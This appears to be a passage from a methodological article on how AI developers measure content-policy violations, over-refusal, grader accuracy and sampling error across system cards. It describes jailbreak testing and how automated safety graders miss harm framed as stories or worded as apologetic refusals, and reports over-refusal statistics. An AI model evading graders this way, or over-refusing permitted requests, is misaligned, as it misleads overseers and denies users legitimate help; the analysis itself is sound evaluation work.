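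An overall score can fall while scores in some categories stay at or near 100%. On single requests about child safety, three of the five Claude models in Anthropic's September card scored 100% through the API, and the other two scored 99.95% and 99.90%.

Once a test is saturated, meaning every recent model passes it, the test cannot show further improvement, but it can still catch a serious decline. A sudden failure is a clear warning that something has gone wrong in training, so OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

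### Prompts that an old model failed

One way to find hard prompts is to collect the ones that an existing model got wrong, but this makes that model look worse than any later model, even one that is no better.

Suppose two equally good models each answer 1,000 prompts, and each fails 100. They both fail the same 40 prompts, and each of them fails another 60 that the other handles properly. A developer builds a challenge set out of the 100 prompts that the older model failed:

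| Prompts in the test | Older model's violation rate | Newer model's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that the older model failed | 100% | 40% |
| The 100 that the newer model failed | 40% | 100% |

The newer model looks much better than the older one in the middle row and much worse in the bottom row, although both rows compare the same two models. Developers often have only the older model when they write the test, so they tend to get the more favorable result, as in the middle row.

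Real models are less predictable than this, since they may respond differently to the same prompt each time. Some of the older model's failures will have been due to chance, and it will pass those prompts if the developer tests it again. Generating new responses therefore reduces the bias but does not remove it.

For readers who want the general result, write *v*₁(*x*) and *v*₂(*x*) for the chances that the older and newer models fail prompt *x*, and *D*(*x*) for that prompt's share of the original pool, as before. A prompt enters the challenge set if the older model fails it once. Assume that the two models find equally many prompts easy and equally many hard, though not necessarily the same ones. On fresh responses, the older model's expected violation rate will then be higher than the newer model's by

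½ · Σ *D*(*x*) · (*v*₁(*x*) − *v*₂(*x*))² ÷ Σ *D*(*x*) · *v*₁(*x*)

The older model's disadvantage is never negative, and it is zero only if both models are equally likely to fail each prompt. It grows as their weaknesses differ more. In the example above, the models differ completely on 120 of the 1,000 prompts, so the formula gives half of 12%, divided by 10%, which is 60 percentage points.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. It had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected".

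Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. These prompts help show whether Astra learned to resist only the particular attacks it saw in training. The comparison with older models is still unfair, because the attackers targeted those models.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is better evidence that Astra improved, because its attackers can change their approach in response to each model's answers and so search for Astra's own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

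The Production Benchmarks probably have some of the same bias, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were not handling well. The bias could be large if those models were the new model's immediate predecessors. If they were much older, the new model and its predecessor would both benefit, and the comparison between those two would be fairer. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as previous thinking models, except on gore. If the prompts came from those previous models' failures, similar scores would count slightly against GPT-5.6.

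A developer could reduce the bias by choosing prompts before looking at any model's responses, or by adding prompts that the new model fails. Adding such prompts takes extra work shortly before a release and makes the new model look worse, so developers have little incentive to do it.

### Harmless prompts and over-refusal

A developer needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones to detect over-refusal. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme for outside researchers, Anthropic asks them to measure both harm and over-refusal as failures.

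The best harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. One example is "Is *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* too violent for a ten-year-old?" The policy allows an answer, but an overcautious model might refuse because the question is about the plot. A developer would learn almost nothing from "What is the capital of Peru?", since no working model refuses it.

Over-refusal used to be a natural result of how developers trained their models. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the traditional approach trained models to help as much as possible if policy allowed a prompt and to refuse outright if it didn't. This works for obviously malicious requests, but works badly when the user's intention is unclear, or when a general answer is fine but a detailed one could be dangerous, as is often the case in biology and cybersecurity.

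With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which trains the model to be as helpful as possible within the limits of the policy. This training focuses on what the response contains, so the model no longer has to sort users into good and bad. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and found gpt-5-thinking considerably more helpful and also safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. Its remaining failures were also less severe.

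But a model that says more than a refusal has more opportunities to break the policy. Fable 5.1's advice about safer injections is an example, whatever training method produced it. The model would have passed if it had refused and said nothing more.

OpenAI shows this trade-off in the GPT-6 Astra card with a chart that plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI calls Astra a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning Astra did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. It also found Astra less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

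Sometimes one model violates the policy less often than another but refuses more harmless prompts. Suppose model A violates the policy on 2% of harmful prompts and refuses 6% of harmless ones, while model B violates it on 3% and refuses 2%. Which model is better depends on which kind of error matters more. A developer might prefer A for a children's toy and B for a hospital.

Anthropic gives both rates for single requests in its September 2026 card, with and without the claude.ai system prompt:

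| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | Not available there | Not available there |

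Through the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the five models but also the lowest harmless response rate. Compared with Fable 5, its harmless response rate was 2.27 points lower and its over-refusal rate was only 0.01 points lower, which looks like a poor trade. Its results were much better on claude.ai, where it beat Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures and practically tied with Fable 5 on harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. The system prompt raised its harmless response rate by almost five points and its over-refusal rate by only a third of a point. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, sums up everyday safety as "a little worse" on single turns but "basically fine".

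One weakness of Anthropic's over-refusal figures is that they count only benign prompts that the model "declined to engage" with. A response that lectured the user before answering her question would apparently not count, although OpenAI looks for needless caveats of this kind.

The other weakness is saturation. Four of the five models refused fewer than 0.1% of the harmless prompts through the API, so a future model has almost no room to improve there. A score of zero also doesn't show that a model never over-refuses. A model that refused none of 1,000 prompts could still have a true over-refusal rate as high as about 0.3% on prompts of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. To learn more, a developer would need harder harmless prompts, such as a question about whether the ending of *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* is worth staying up for, which an overcautious model might refuse to answer and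 a careless one might answer by giving the ending away.

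## How responses are graded

A violation rate depends on the grader as well as on the model and the prompts. A strict grader and a lenient one can give the same model very different scores. When violations are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the violations it finds.

### From response to label

Grading starts with a written rule. A usable rule defines its terms, lists exceptions, and gives examples of responses that barely comply with the policy and responses that barely break it. "Do not reveal the ending of a mystery novel" is a poor rule because a grader can't tell from it whether the name of the killer's accomplice counts as part of the ending.

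The developer then writes instructions for the grader. If the grader is a language model, the instructions are a prompt containing the rule, the conversation and a question about the response. They must also specify which part of the conversation to judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had each grader label only the last response in a conversation, and only for one type of misbehaviour. Judging only the last response makes sense in a deployment simulation because an older model wrote the earlier ones.

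Some graders label each response as either "violation" or "no violation". Others rate severity, and the developer picks the level at which a response fails. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, people labelled responses on a five-level scale on which levels 3 to 5 failed. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test built on counselling conversations, also has five levels but counts level 2 and above as harmful. Moving the threshold by one level can change the violation rate a good deal for the same responses.

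Last, people may check some of the labels. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using the company's own models to grade Claude's responses, "with human review as an additional check for accuracy". The choice of which labels to review matters a lot, as Google's example below shows.

### People, classifiers and language models

Human raters are the slowest and most expensive graders, but they can apply a new rule as soon as they have read it, and they are good at noticing irony or unusual context. They also get tired and disagree about borderline cases. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that handle sound and video, agreement among three trained annotators scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

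A trained classifier is a model that has learned a fixed set of categories from thousands of labelled examples. It uses little enough compute to run on every message in a product, and it normally gives the same text the same label each time. But when the developer changes the policy, the classifier needs new examples and more training. It can also learn to rely on irrelevant features of its examples, such as the style in which violations tend to be written.

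A language-model grader is given the policy in its prompt, so the developer can change the rule by editing the prompt. It costs more per response than a small classifier, and its verdicts may depend on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that label content against a written policy. In its *Technical Report* (2025) on the models, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning about a policy is also slow, so the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal grader, Safety Reasoner, should examine. Speed matters less in a pre-release test, where no user is waiting for a reply.

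The cheapest way to grade responses is with a program that searches for telltale words, but it works badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how rewording a prompt affects safety results, such a program labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

### Hard cases

Most responses are easy to grade. The difficult ones can be illustrated with the policy against spoiling *The Lamp at Harrow Pier*.

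Automated graders can miss prohibited content when it appears in fiction. For example, a short story in which a retired detective tells her nephew who committed the lighthouse murder gives away the ending as surely as a direct answer would. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles: as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels matched the originals almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not changed which responses were harmful. But when the responses read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. A third classifier, LLaMA Guard, missed slightly fewer than before but raised more false alarms. WildGuard's increase amounts to only five of the 50 harmful responses, so chance could explain it more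 easily than HarmBench's.

Quotation causes the opposite mistake, in which the grader flags an acceptable response. If a user pastes in a review that names the killer and asks for a French translation, the response will contain the forbidden fact but tell her nothing new. A grader that sees only the response will probably call it a violation. The same goes for a response to a teacher who asks the model to explain a racist pamphlet her class is studying. For these cases, the grader needs the whole conversation and a rule about quotation.

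Partial help is hard to grade, even for careful people. For example, a model might decline to name the killer but mention that it was one of the two men on the pier that night. On the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response passes at level 2 if it redirects the user or gives "incomplete information", and fails at level 3 if it gives some relevant information with caveats or "incomplete instructions". Two reasonable raters could easily disagree about which of these levels fits the response about the killer, and therefore about whether it passes.

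A response can be worded as a refusal and still reveal what it claims to withhold, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't tell you that the harbourmaster did it." A grader that looks for refusals will pass it. Apologies seem particularly likely to mislead language models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that adding an apologetic opening could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%.

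Whether a wrong answer breaks a rule depends on what the rule is for. Suppose a model is told not to spoil a mystery novel, and it confidently accuses the keeper's innocent sister. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would fail that response, because they judged whether the model was willing to comply with the request and ignored whether its information was correct. In the multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scored responses on whether they could meaningfully facilitate harm, so a useless answer might pass.

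### Why rare violations are hard to count

Three numbers describe how well a grader works. **Sensitivity** is the share of true violations that it flags, the **false-positive rate** is the share of acceptable responses that it flags, and **precision** is the share of its flags that are correct. For a given kind of response, only precision depends on how common violations are.

Take 100,000 responses from ordinary use, of which 20 are true violations. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so it makes only one false alarm per 2,000 acceptable responses:

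correct flags = 90% × 20 = 18

false alarms = 0.05% × 99,980 ≈ 50

The grader reports about 68 violations, more than three times the true number. Only 18 are real, which gives a precision of 26%.

On a challenge set of 100,000 responses, 10% of which are violations, the same grader would correctly flag 9,000 responses and wrongly flag 45. Its precision would be 9,000 ÷ 9,045, or 99.5%. A developer who checked the grader's flags on the challenge set would find almost no mistakes, and could then use it on ordinary traffic, where about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

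The figure of 20 per 100,000 is realistic. Williams and colleagues measured 13.7 graphic-violence violations per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 in ordinary use, 3.7 for self-harm and 110.2 for sexual content. The graders behind these figures must have had very low false-positive rates. If the self-harm grader had wrongly flagged 0.05% of acceptable responses, it would have reported at least 50 violations per 100,000. Its false-positive rate on this traffic therefore cannot have been much above 0.004%. Even so, false alarms could account for most of the 3.7 or very little of it. OpenAI's forecasts depend on graders like these, and in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI warns that the labels "may be limited in their precision especially for low prevalence behaviors".

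The four public classifiers that Eiras and colleagues tested had false-positive rates between 10% and 22% before any rewriting. Those rates were measured on harmless responses in a dataset made for testing graders, where many of the prompts are harmful. They would presumably be much lower on recipes and homework, so a developer can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text holds for another.

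### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Write *t* for the true violation rate, *o* for the observed rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. The grader's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

*o* = *s* · *t* + *f* · (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

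In the example, the observed rate is 68 per 100,000, or 0.068%:

*t* = (0.068% − 0.05%) ÷ (90% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.02%

This is 20 per 100,000, the right answer. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

The developer has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the grader's. The next table shows how the formula's result changes if the grader flags the same number of responses as before but the developer uses slightly different error rates.

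| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected rate, ordinary use | Corrected rate, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 20 per 100,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.04% | 90% | 31 per 100,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.07% | 90% | −2 per 100,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 23 per 100,000 | 11.3% |

In ordinary use, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by half, and an error of two hundredths makes it negative, which is impossible. Such errors barely change the challenge-set result, so there the developer mainly needs to get the sensitivity right.

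The variance of the corrected rate explains the pattern. In the notation used here, the formula that Lee and colleagues give is

[ *o*(1 − *o*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² · *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *h* + *t*² · *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *k* ] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of responses graded, and *h* and *k* are the numbers of harmless responses and violations that people labelled. The first term is ordinary sampling error, the second is uncertainty about the false-positive rate, and the third is uncertainty about sensitivity. When violations are rare, (1 − *t*)² is close to 1 and barely reduces the second term, while *t*² is so small that the third term is negligible.

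Correcting a grader's score for its errors can take a very large number of human labels when violations are rare. If a grader correctly classifies 90% of one class and 70% of the other, and its raw score is 30%, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. In the rare-violation example, the grader would be expected to wrongly flag only five of even 10,000 labelled harmless responses, so the corrected estimate of 20 per 100,000 would have a margin of roughly 50 either way.

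A grader's error rates may also differ between the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this with answers to academic questions. On biology questions, one grader's value of *s* − *f*, the denominator in the correction, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A grader that guessed at random would score 0. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models led to the wrong model being ranked as more accurate, with high confidence, after the correction. Safety tests could have the same problem, since a model that refuses outright is easier to grade than one that gives partial help.

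### How well language models grade safety

Several studies found that language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people rated 80 examples for severity. For final responses, the correlation between a model's ratings and a person's was 0.82 on average, compared with 0.78 between two people. *Omni-SafetyBench* used five language models as graders and took their majority vote. On 500 responses, the vote matched the human majority least often on whether a response was harmful, mainly because of cases where the harm was implicit.

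These studies mostly report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because plain agreement can be almost meaningless when most responses get the same label. In the example with 20 violations, a grader that passed everything would find no violations but still agree with a perfect human rater on 99.98% of responses. Its kappa would be 0. *MHSafeEval* has a milder version of this problem. Its language-model grader agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

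Two graders can also count almost the same number of unsafe responses but disagree about which ones are unsafe. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the main grader agreed closely with a human annotator on a set of 185 responses (κ = 0.86). The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model from a different company, grade 250 responses. Both graders marked about 21 as unsafe, but they disagreed on 12 of the 250.

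*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used an automated grader to pick out responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of these. They then tested four other graders on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the four graders did only slightly better than guessing. One correctly graded just 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to undisguised harmful requests. Taking a vote among the graders didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

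These errors changed which attack looked strongest. The Best-of-N attack makes many attempts and keeps the response a grader rates most harmful, which gives the grader many chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the grader's precision.

The "coin flip" in the title applies to the graders and responses in this study, not to grading in general. The harmless half of the sample consisted entirely of responses that one automated grader had wrongly flagged, so similar graders were likely to get them wrong too. Plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right, were mostly absent. The graders tested were also specialised models, some of them quite small and old by 2026. Since people labelled only flagged responses, the study can't show how many violations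 the first grader missed. That grader's precision is also unclear, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, which is reversed. If the counts are right, more than three quarters of the first grader's flags were false alarms.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested graders' consistency instead of their accuracy. They had GPT-4o mini respond to 356 prompts, some about violence and similar harms and the rest about regulated advice (such as finance) and automated decisions. They translated the responses into five languages and rewrote the advice responses in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict at the end. Six language models then graded the different versions, and a reliable grader should give every version of a response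 the same grade.

Most graders were fairly consistent across languages about violence but not about financial advice. Command A's safety verdicts matched in 98.7% of the advice comparisons, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same label. The graders also disagreed with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. This looks more like a disagreement about the rule than a failure to understand the text. The researchers asked whether each response was safe but gave no detailed policy on financial advice, so a developer that gives its grader a precise rule should see less of this disagreement.

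### Models that grade their own family

OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own models to grade their models' responses. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 Thinking to label responses from GPT-5 and its successors. This lets the developer control the grader and avoid sending private conversations to a competitor, but the two models may share blind spots. If training has led a model to treat a certain kind of harm-reduction advice as acceptable, a grader with similar training may do the same.

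There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with content policies. The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues offers one suggestive case, in which GPT-4o mini wrote the responses and was also one of the six graders. It gave all its own advice responses the same safety verdict in all six languages, apparently "safe", while Haiku rated most of them unsafe. But Llama 3.3, from a different company, was almost as uniform, so the pattern may have nothing to do with self-grading.

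A developer could learn more by having another company's model and some human raters grade the same responses, without telling them which model wrote each one. Williams and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They describe their measurements as "validated but may be imperfect" and give no error rates for the graders.

### What developers disclose about their graders

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a grader's verdicts match trusted labels, in which direction it errs, and whether its decisions depend on how its instructions are worded. The first two require trusted labels, and the third requires trying several wordings. Statistics that show only that a grader is consistent don't measure any of the three.

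Developers rarely publish error rates for their graders, and the content section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives none. The GPT-5 card reports an accuracy check for a different grader, which looks for factual errors. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with people on 75% of claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to correctly spot errors that people missed, so human labels are not always a reliable standard either.

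OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard describes an internal test in which each grader had to apply several policies to a text at once. OpenAI counted a grader as correct only if every label was right. Safety Reasoner managed this 52.2% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. A grader can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. For example, if there were ten policies and a grader was right about each 93% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies there were, so readers can't work out the accuracy for a single policy.

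On two older datasets, the same graders had F1 scores of around 80%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, so a score of 80% could mean 80% on both, or 70% precision and 93% sensitivity. Neither result gives the false-positive rate, which a reader would need to correct a score in a system card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports automated safety scores that differ from the previous model's by 0.1 to 0.33 percentage points. The company expects these scores to vary, so its staff review flagged content for anything egregious or dangerous. According to the card, this review confirmed that "losses", the responses that counted against the model, were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious".

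This is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but a reader can't tell how many responses the staff reviewed or how they defined "egregious". It also matters which explanation accounts for most of the losses. The score was about right if 95% of them were real but mild violations, but if 95% were false positives, the model broke the policy much less often than its score implied. "Overwhelmingly" also allows for some losses that were neither mistaken nor mild, and if those were 1% of 1,000 losses, there would be ten egregious violations.

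The review also can't reveal violations that the automated grader missed, because the staff looked only at flagged content. It measures the grader's precision but not its sensitivity. If a developer removes the false alarms but doesn't correct for the misses, its corrected rate will be too low. With a sensitivity of 90%, a true violation rate of 10% would come out as 9%.

To find violations the grader missed, reviewers have to read responses it passed. This rarely works in ordinary traffic. In the example with 20 violations, the grader missed two, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of the responses it passed would have about a 2% chance of finding either. It is much more practical on a challenge set. If 100 of 1,000 responses are violations and the grader misses ten, a reviewer who reads 200 of the responses it passed has about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

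## How scores are compared between checkpoints and models

A violation rate of 4% on spoiler prompts is hard to judge by itself. A developer mostly wants to know whether it is higher than last week's rate or the rate of the model its customers already use. Most safety claims in system cards are comparisons of this kind. Many published differences are small enough to be due to chance, and readers can rarely combine results from one card with those from the next.

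### Testing during training

Developers save checkpoints as they train a model, and can test any of them as they would the finished model. The scores first show whether the safety training is working, and later whether training for another purpose, such as coding, has undone part of it.

Suppose checkpoint 11 reveals the ending of *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* in 2% of spoiler tests and checkpoint 12 in 5%. Staff first check that the increase is real by reading the flagged responses and perhaps running the test again. If it is, they look for what changed between the two checkpoints. The latest training data may have contained thousands of book summaries. They could go back to checkpoint 11 and train without the summaries, add examples of good responses, or add a filter without changing the model.

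For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran automated and human evaluations "continuously throughout and after the model's training", while specialist teams from outside the development team searched for weaknesses and passed on their high-level findings. Ethics and safety reviews followed before the release.

Anthropic also tested for harmful content throughout the finetuning of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Its policy experts passed their findings to the finetuning team, which improved later versions. For dangerous capabilities, the company tested several snapshots of each model and found that some were better at biology and others at hacking or working autonomously. It compiled the scores of all the snapshots into a report for its decision-makers, but its system card mostly gives results for the final model.

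Considering every snapshot is a cautious way to judge capabilities, because a skill that appears in one may be latent in the others. For content policy, readers mainly need results for the version that people will use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, though outside testers of the refusal policy had an early snapshot. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI reported results from a near-final checkpoint. Readers cannot check how much the last rounds of training changed the model, though the change may be very small.

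### Launch thresholds

Some tests have a pass mark. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro met the "required launch thresholds" that the company's expert teams had developed for child safety. Google DeepMind does not publish the thresholds or the model's scores.

How much a pass shows about a model's violation rate depends on the number of prompts as well as the threshold. Suppose a model may launch if it fails no more than 1% of the test prompts. A model with a true violation rate of 2% would still pass a 300-prompt test about 15% of the time, by failing three prompts or fewer, but it would almost never pass a 3,000-prompt test.

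For other content, Google mainly compares the new model with the old one. Its red teams found Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety "similar" to that of Gemini 3.0 Pro. A relative standard is practical when nobody knows the right violation rate for a deliberately difficult test, but it allows gradual decline. If each release's violation rate could be half a percentage point higher than the last, the rate could rise by five points over ten releases without any release failing the check.

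A regression also doesn't necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August ChatGPT update, compares the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On hard prompts, the violation rate rose from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content and from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore. OpenAI found both increases statistically significant. It released the model with an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content, and further protections against gore and sexual content for users it believes may be under 18.

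### Google's relative scores

Google's cards give the automated results only as changes from an earlier model. These are the five results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | +0.10% (non-egregious) | Worse |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% (non-egregious) | Worse |
| Image to text safety | −0.33% | Better |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% | Better |
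| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% | Better |

The last column is not in the card. Google DeepMind marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but it explains the signs in writing only for tone, where a positive number is better. Other cards show how to read the remaining signs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), an increase on a safety test means a higher violation rate, and more recent cards have "Lower is better" beside the rows for safety and unjustified refusals. The label "non-egregious" also makes sense only for a result that got worse.

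Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on safety and tone. The three safety changes average −0.04 points, a very slight improvement, but the model did not outperform its predecessor on two of the three tests.

The card reports changes in percentage points but gives no starting rates, so readers can't work out the actual rates or the relative size of a change. An increase of 0.10 points could be a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, which would mean 50% more violations, or from 20.0% to 20.1%, which would mean only 0.5% more.

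A large drop in the violation rate between models puts a minimum on the older model's rate. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate on the text test was 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have failed at least 10.4% of that test, which suggests that the prompts were fairly difficult.

Google released three models in its faster, cheaper Flash line in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists their cards with the dates July 21, August 13 and September 2. The changes below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (all 2026). Lower is better in every row except tone.

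| Test | 3.6 against 3.5 | 3.7 against 3.6 | 3.8 against 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Multilingual safety | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image to text safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

In July, the multilingual violation rate fell by 5.45 points, and Google wrote that the new model "outperforms" the old one. After the rate rose by 5.4 points in September, Google wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". Nobody outside the company can tell whether "slightly" is fair without knowing the starting rate. The word might be fair for a rise from 30% to 35.4%, but not for one from 1% to 6.4%.

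Unjustified refusals increased three times in a row, by 2.19 points in total, while each card described them as low. But Google warns in each card that it has improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The August and September changes may come from different prompts or graders, in which case the total does not measure a change in the models.

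Larger regressions appeared in 2025. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had violation rates 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text and 9.6 points higher on images. By the general release in June, the increases had grown to 8.7 and 12.9 points. Google DeepMind compares both versions with the same older model in one table, so readers can see that the finished version did worse than the preview.

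Google had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models may have refused wrongly. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Google's reviewers found that the real losses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction. A separate team ran "assurance evaluations" and found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The card gives no numbers for these evaluations, so it is unclear why the two sets of tests led to such different conclusions.

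### Sampling error

Is a change of 0.10 points real? A test contains only some of the prompts that a developer could have written, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. The measured rate will therefore vary even if the model stays the same. With *n* independent prompts and a true violation rate *p*, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

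If the true rate is 1% and the test uses 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of measured rates will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

A comparison involves two uncertain rates. If each model answers its own sample of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 · √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂ )

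Suppose the old model fails 1.0% of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 1.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +1.0 percentage points, so the new model could easily be better even though it scored worse.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of prompts needed per model is then

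*n* ≈ 7.85 · [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For rates of 0.95% and 1.05%, this comes to about 155,000 prompts. The same 0.1-point difference requires about 1.4 million near a rate of 10%, and nearly 16,000 even between 0.05% and 0.15%. Google publishes neither its rates nor its numbers of prompts, but unless its tests are very large, the changes of 0.10 and 0.11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably indistinguishable from no change.

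The interval formula fails when a model passes every prompt, because it gives a margin of zero. A model with violation rate *p* passes *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, the highest violation rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score. To show that a model breaks a rule less than once in 100,000 prompts of a given kind, a developer would need about 300,000 prompts and no failures.

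Some published tests seem to use very few prompts. In OpenAI's August table, every hate score is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, and every extremism score is 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906. If each prompt counts once, the smallest test sets that could produce these scores have 57 prompts for hate and 53 for extremism. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant had a perfect hate score, but with 57 prompts its true violation rate could have been as high as 5%. The June version's score of 0.965 would mean two failures out of 57.

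OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June model on extremism. With 53 prompts, their scores of 0.906 and 0.943 would correspond to five and three failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +14 percentage points. "Comparable" therefore means only that the test did not detect a difference. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the violation rate from 5.7%, OpenAI would need about 380 prompts per model.

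False alarms are also a problem, because two equally safe models will show a statistically significant difference on about one test in 20. Across eight independent categories, the chance of at least one such result is 34%. A developer that compares 50 checkpoints in eight categories makes 400 comparisons and should expect about 20 false alarms, half of which will look like improvements.

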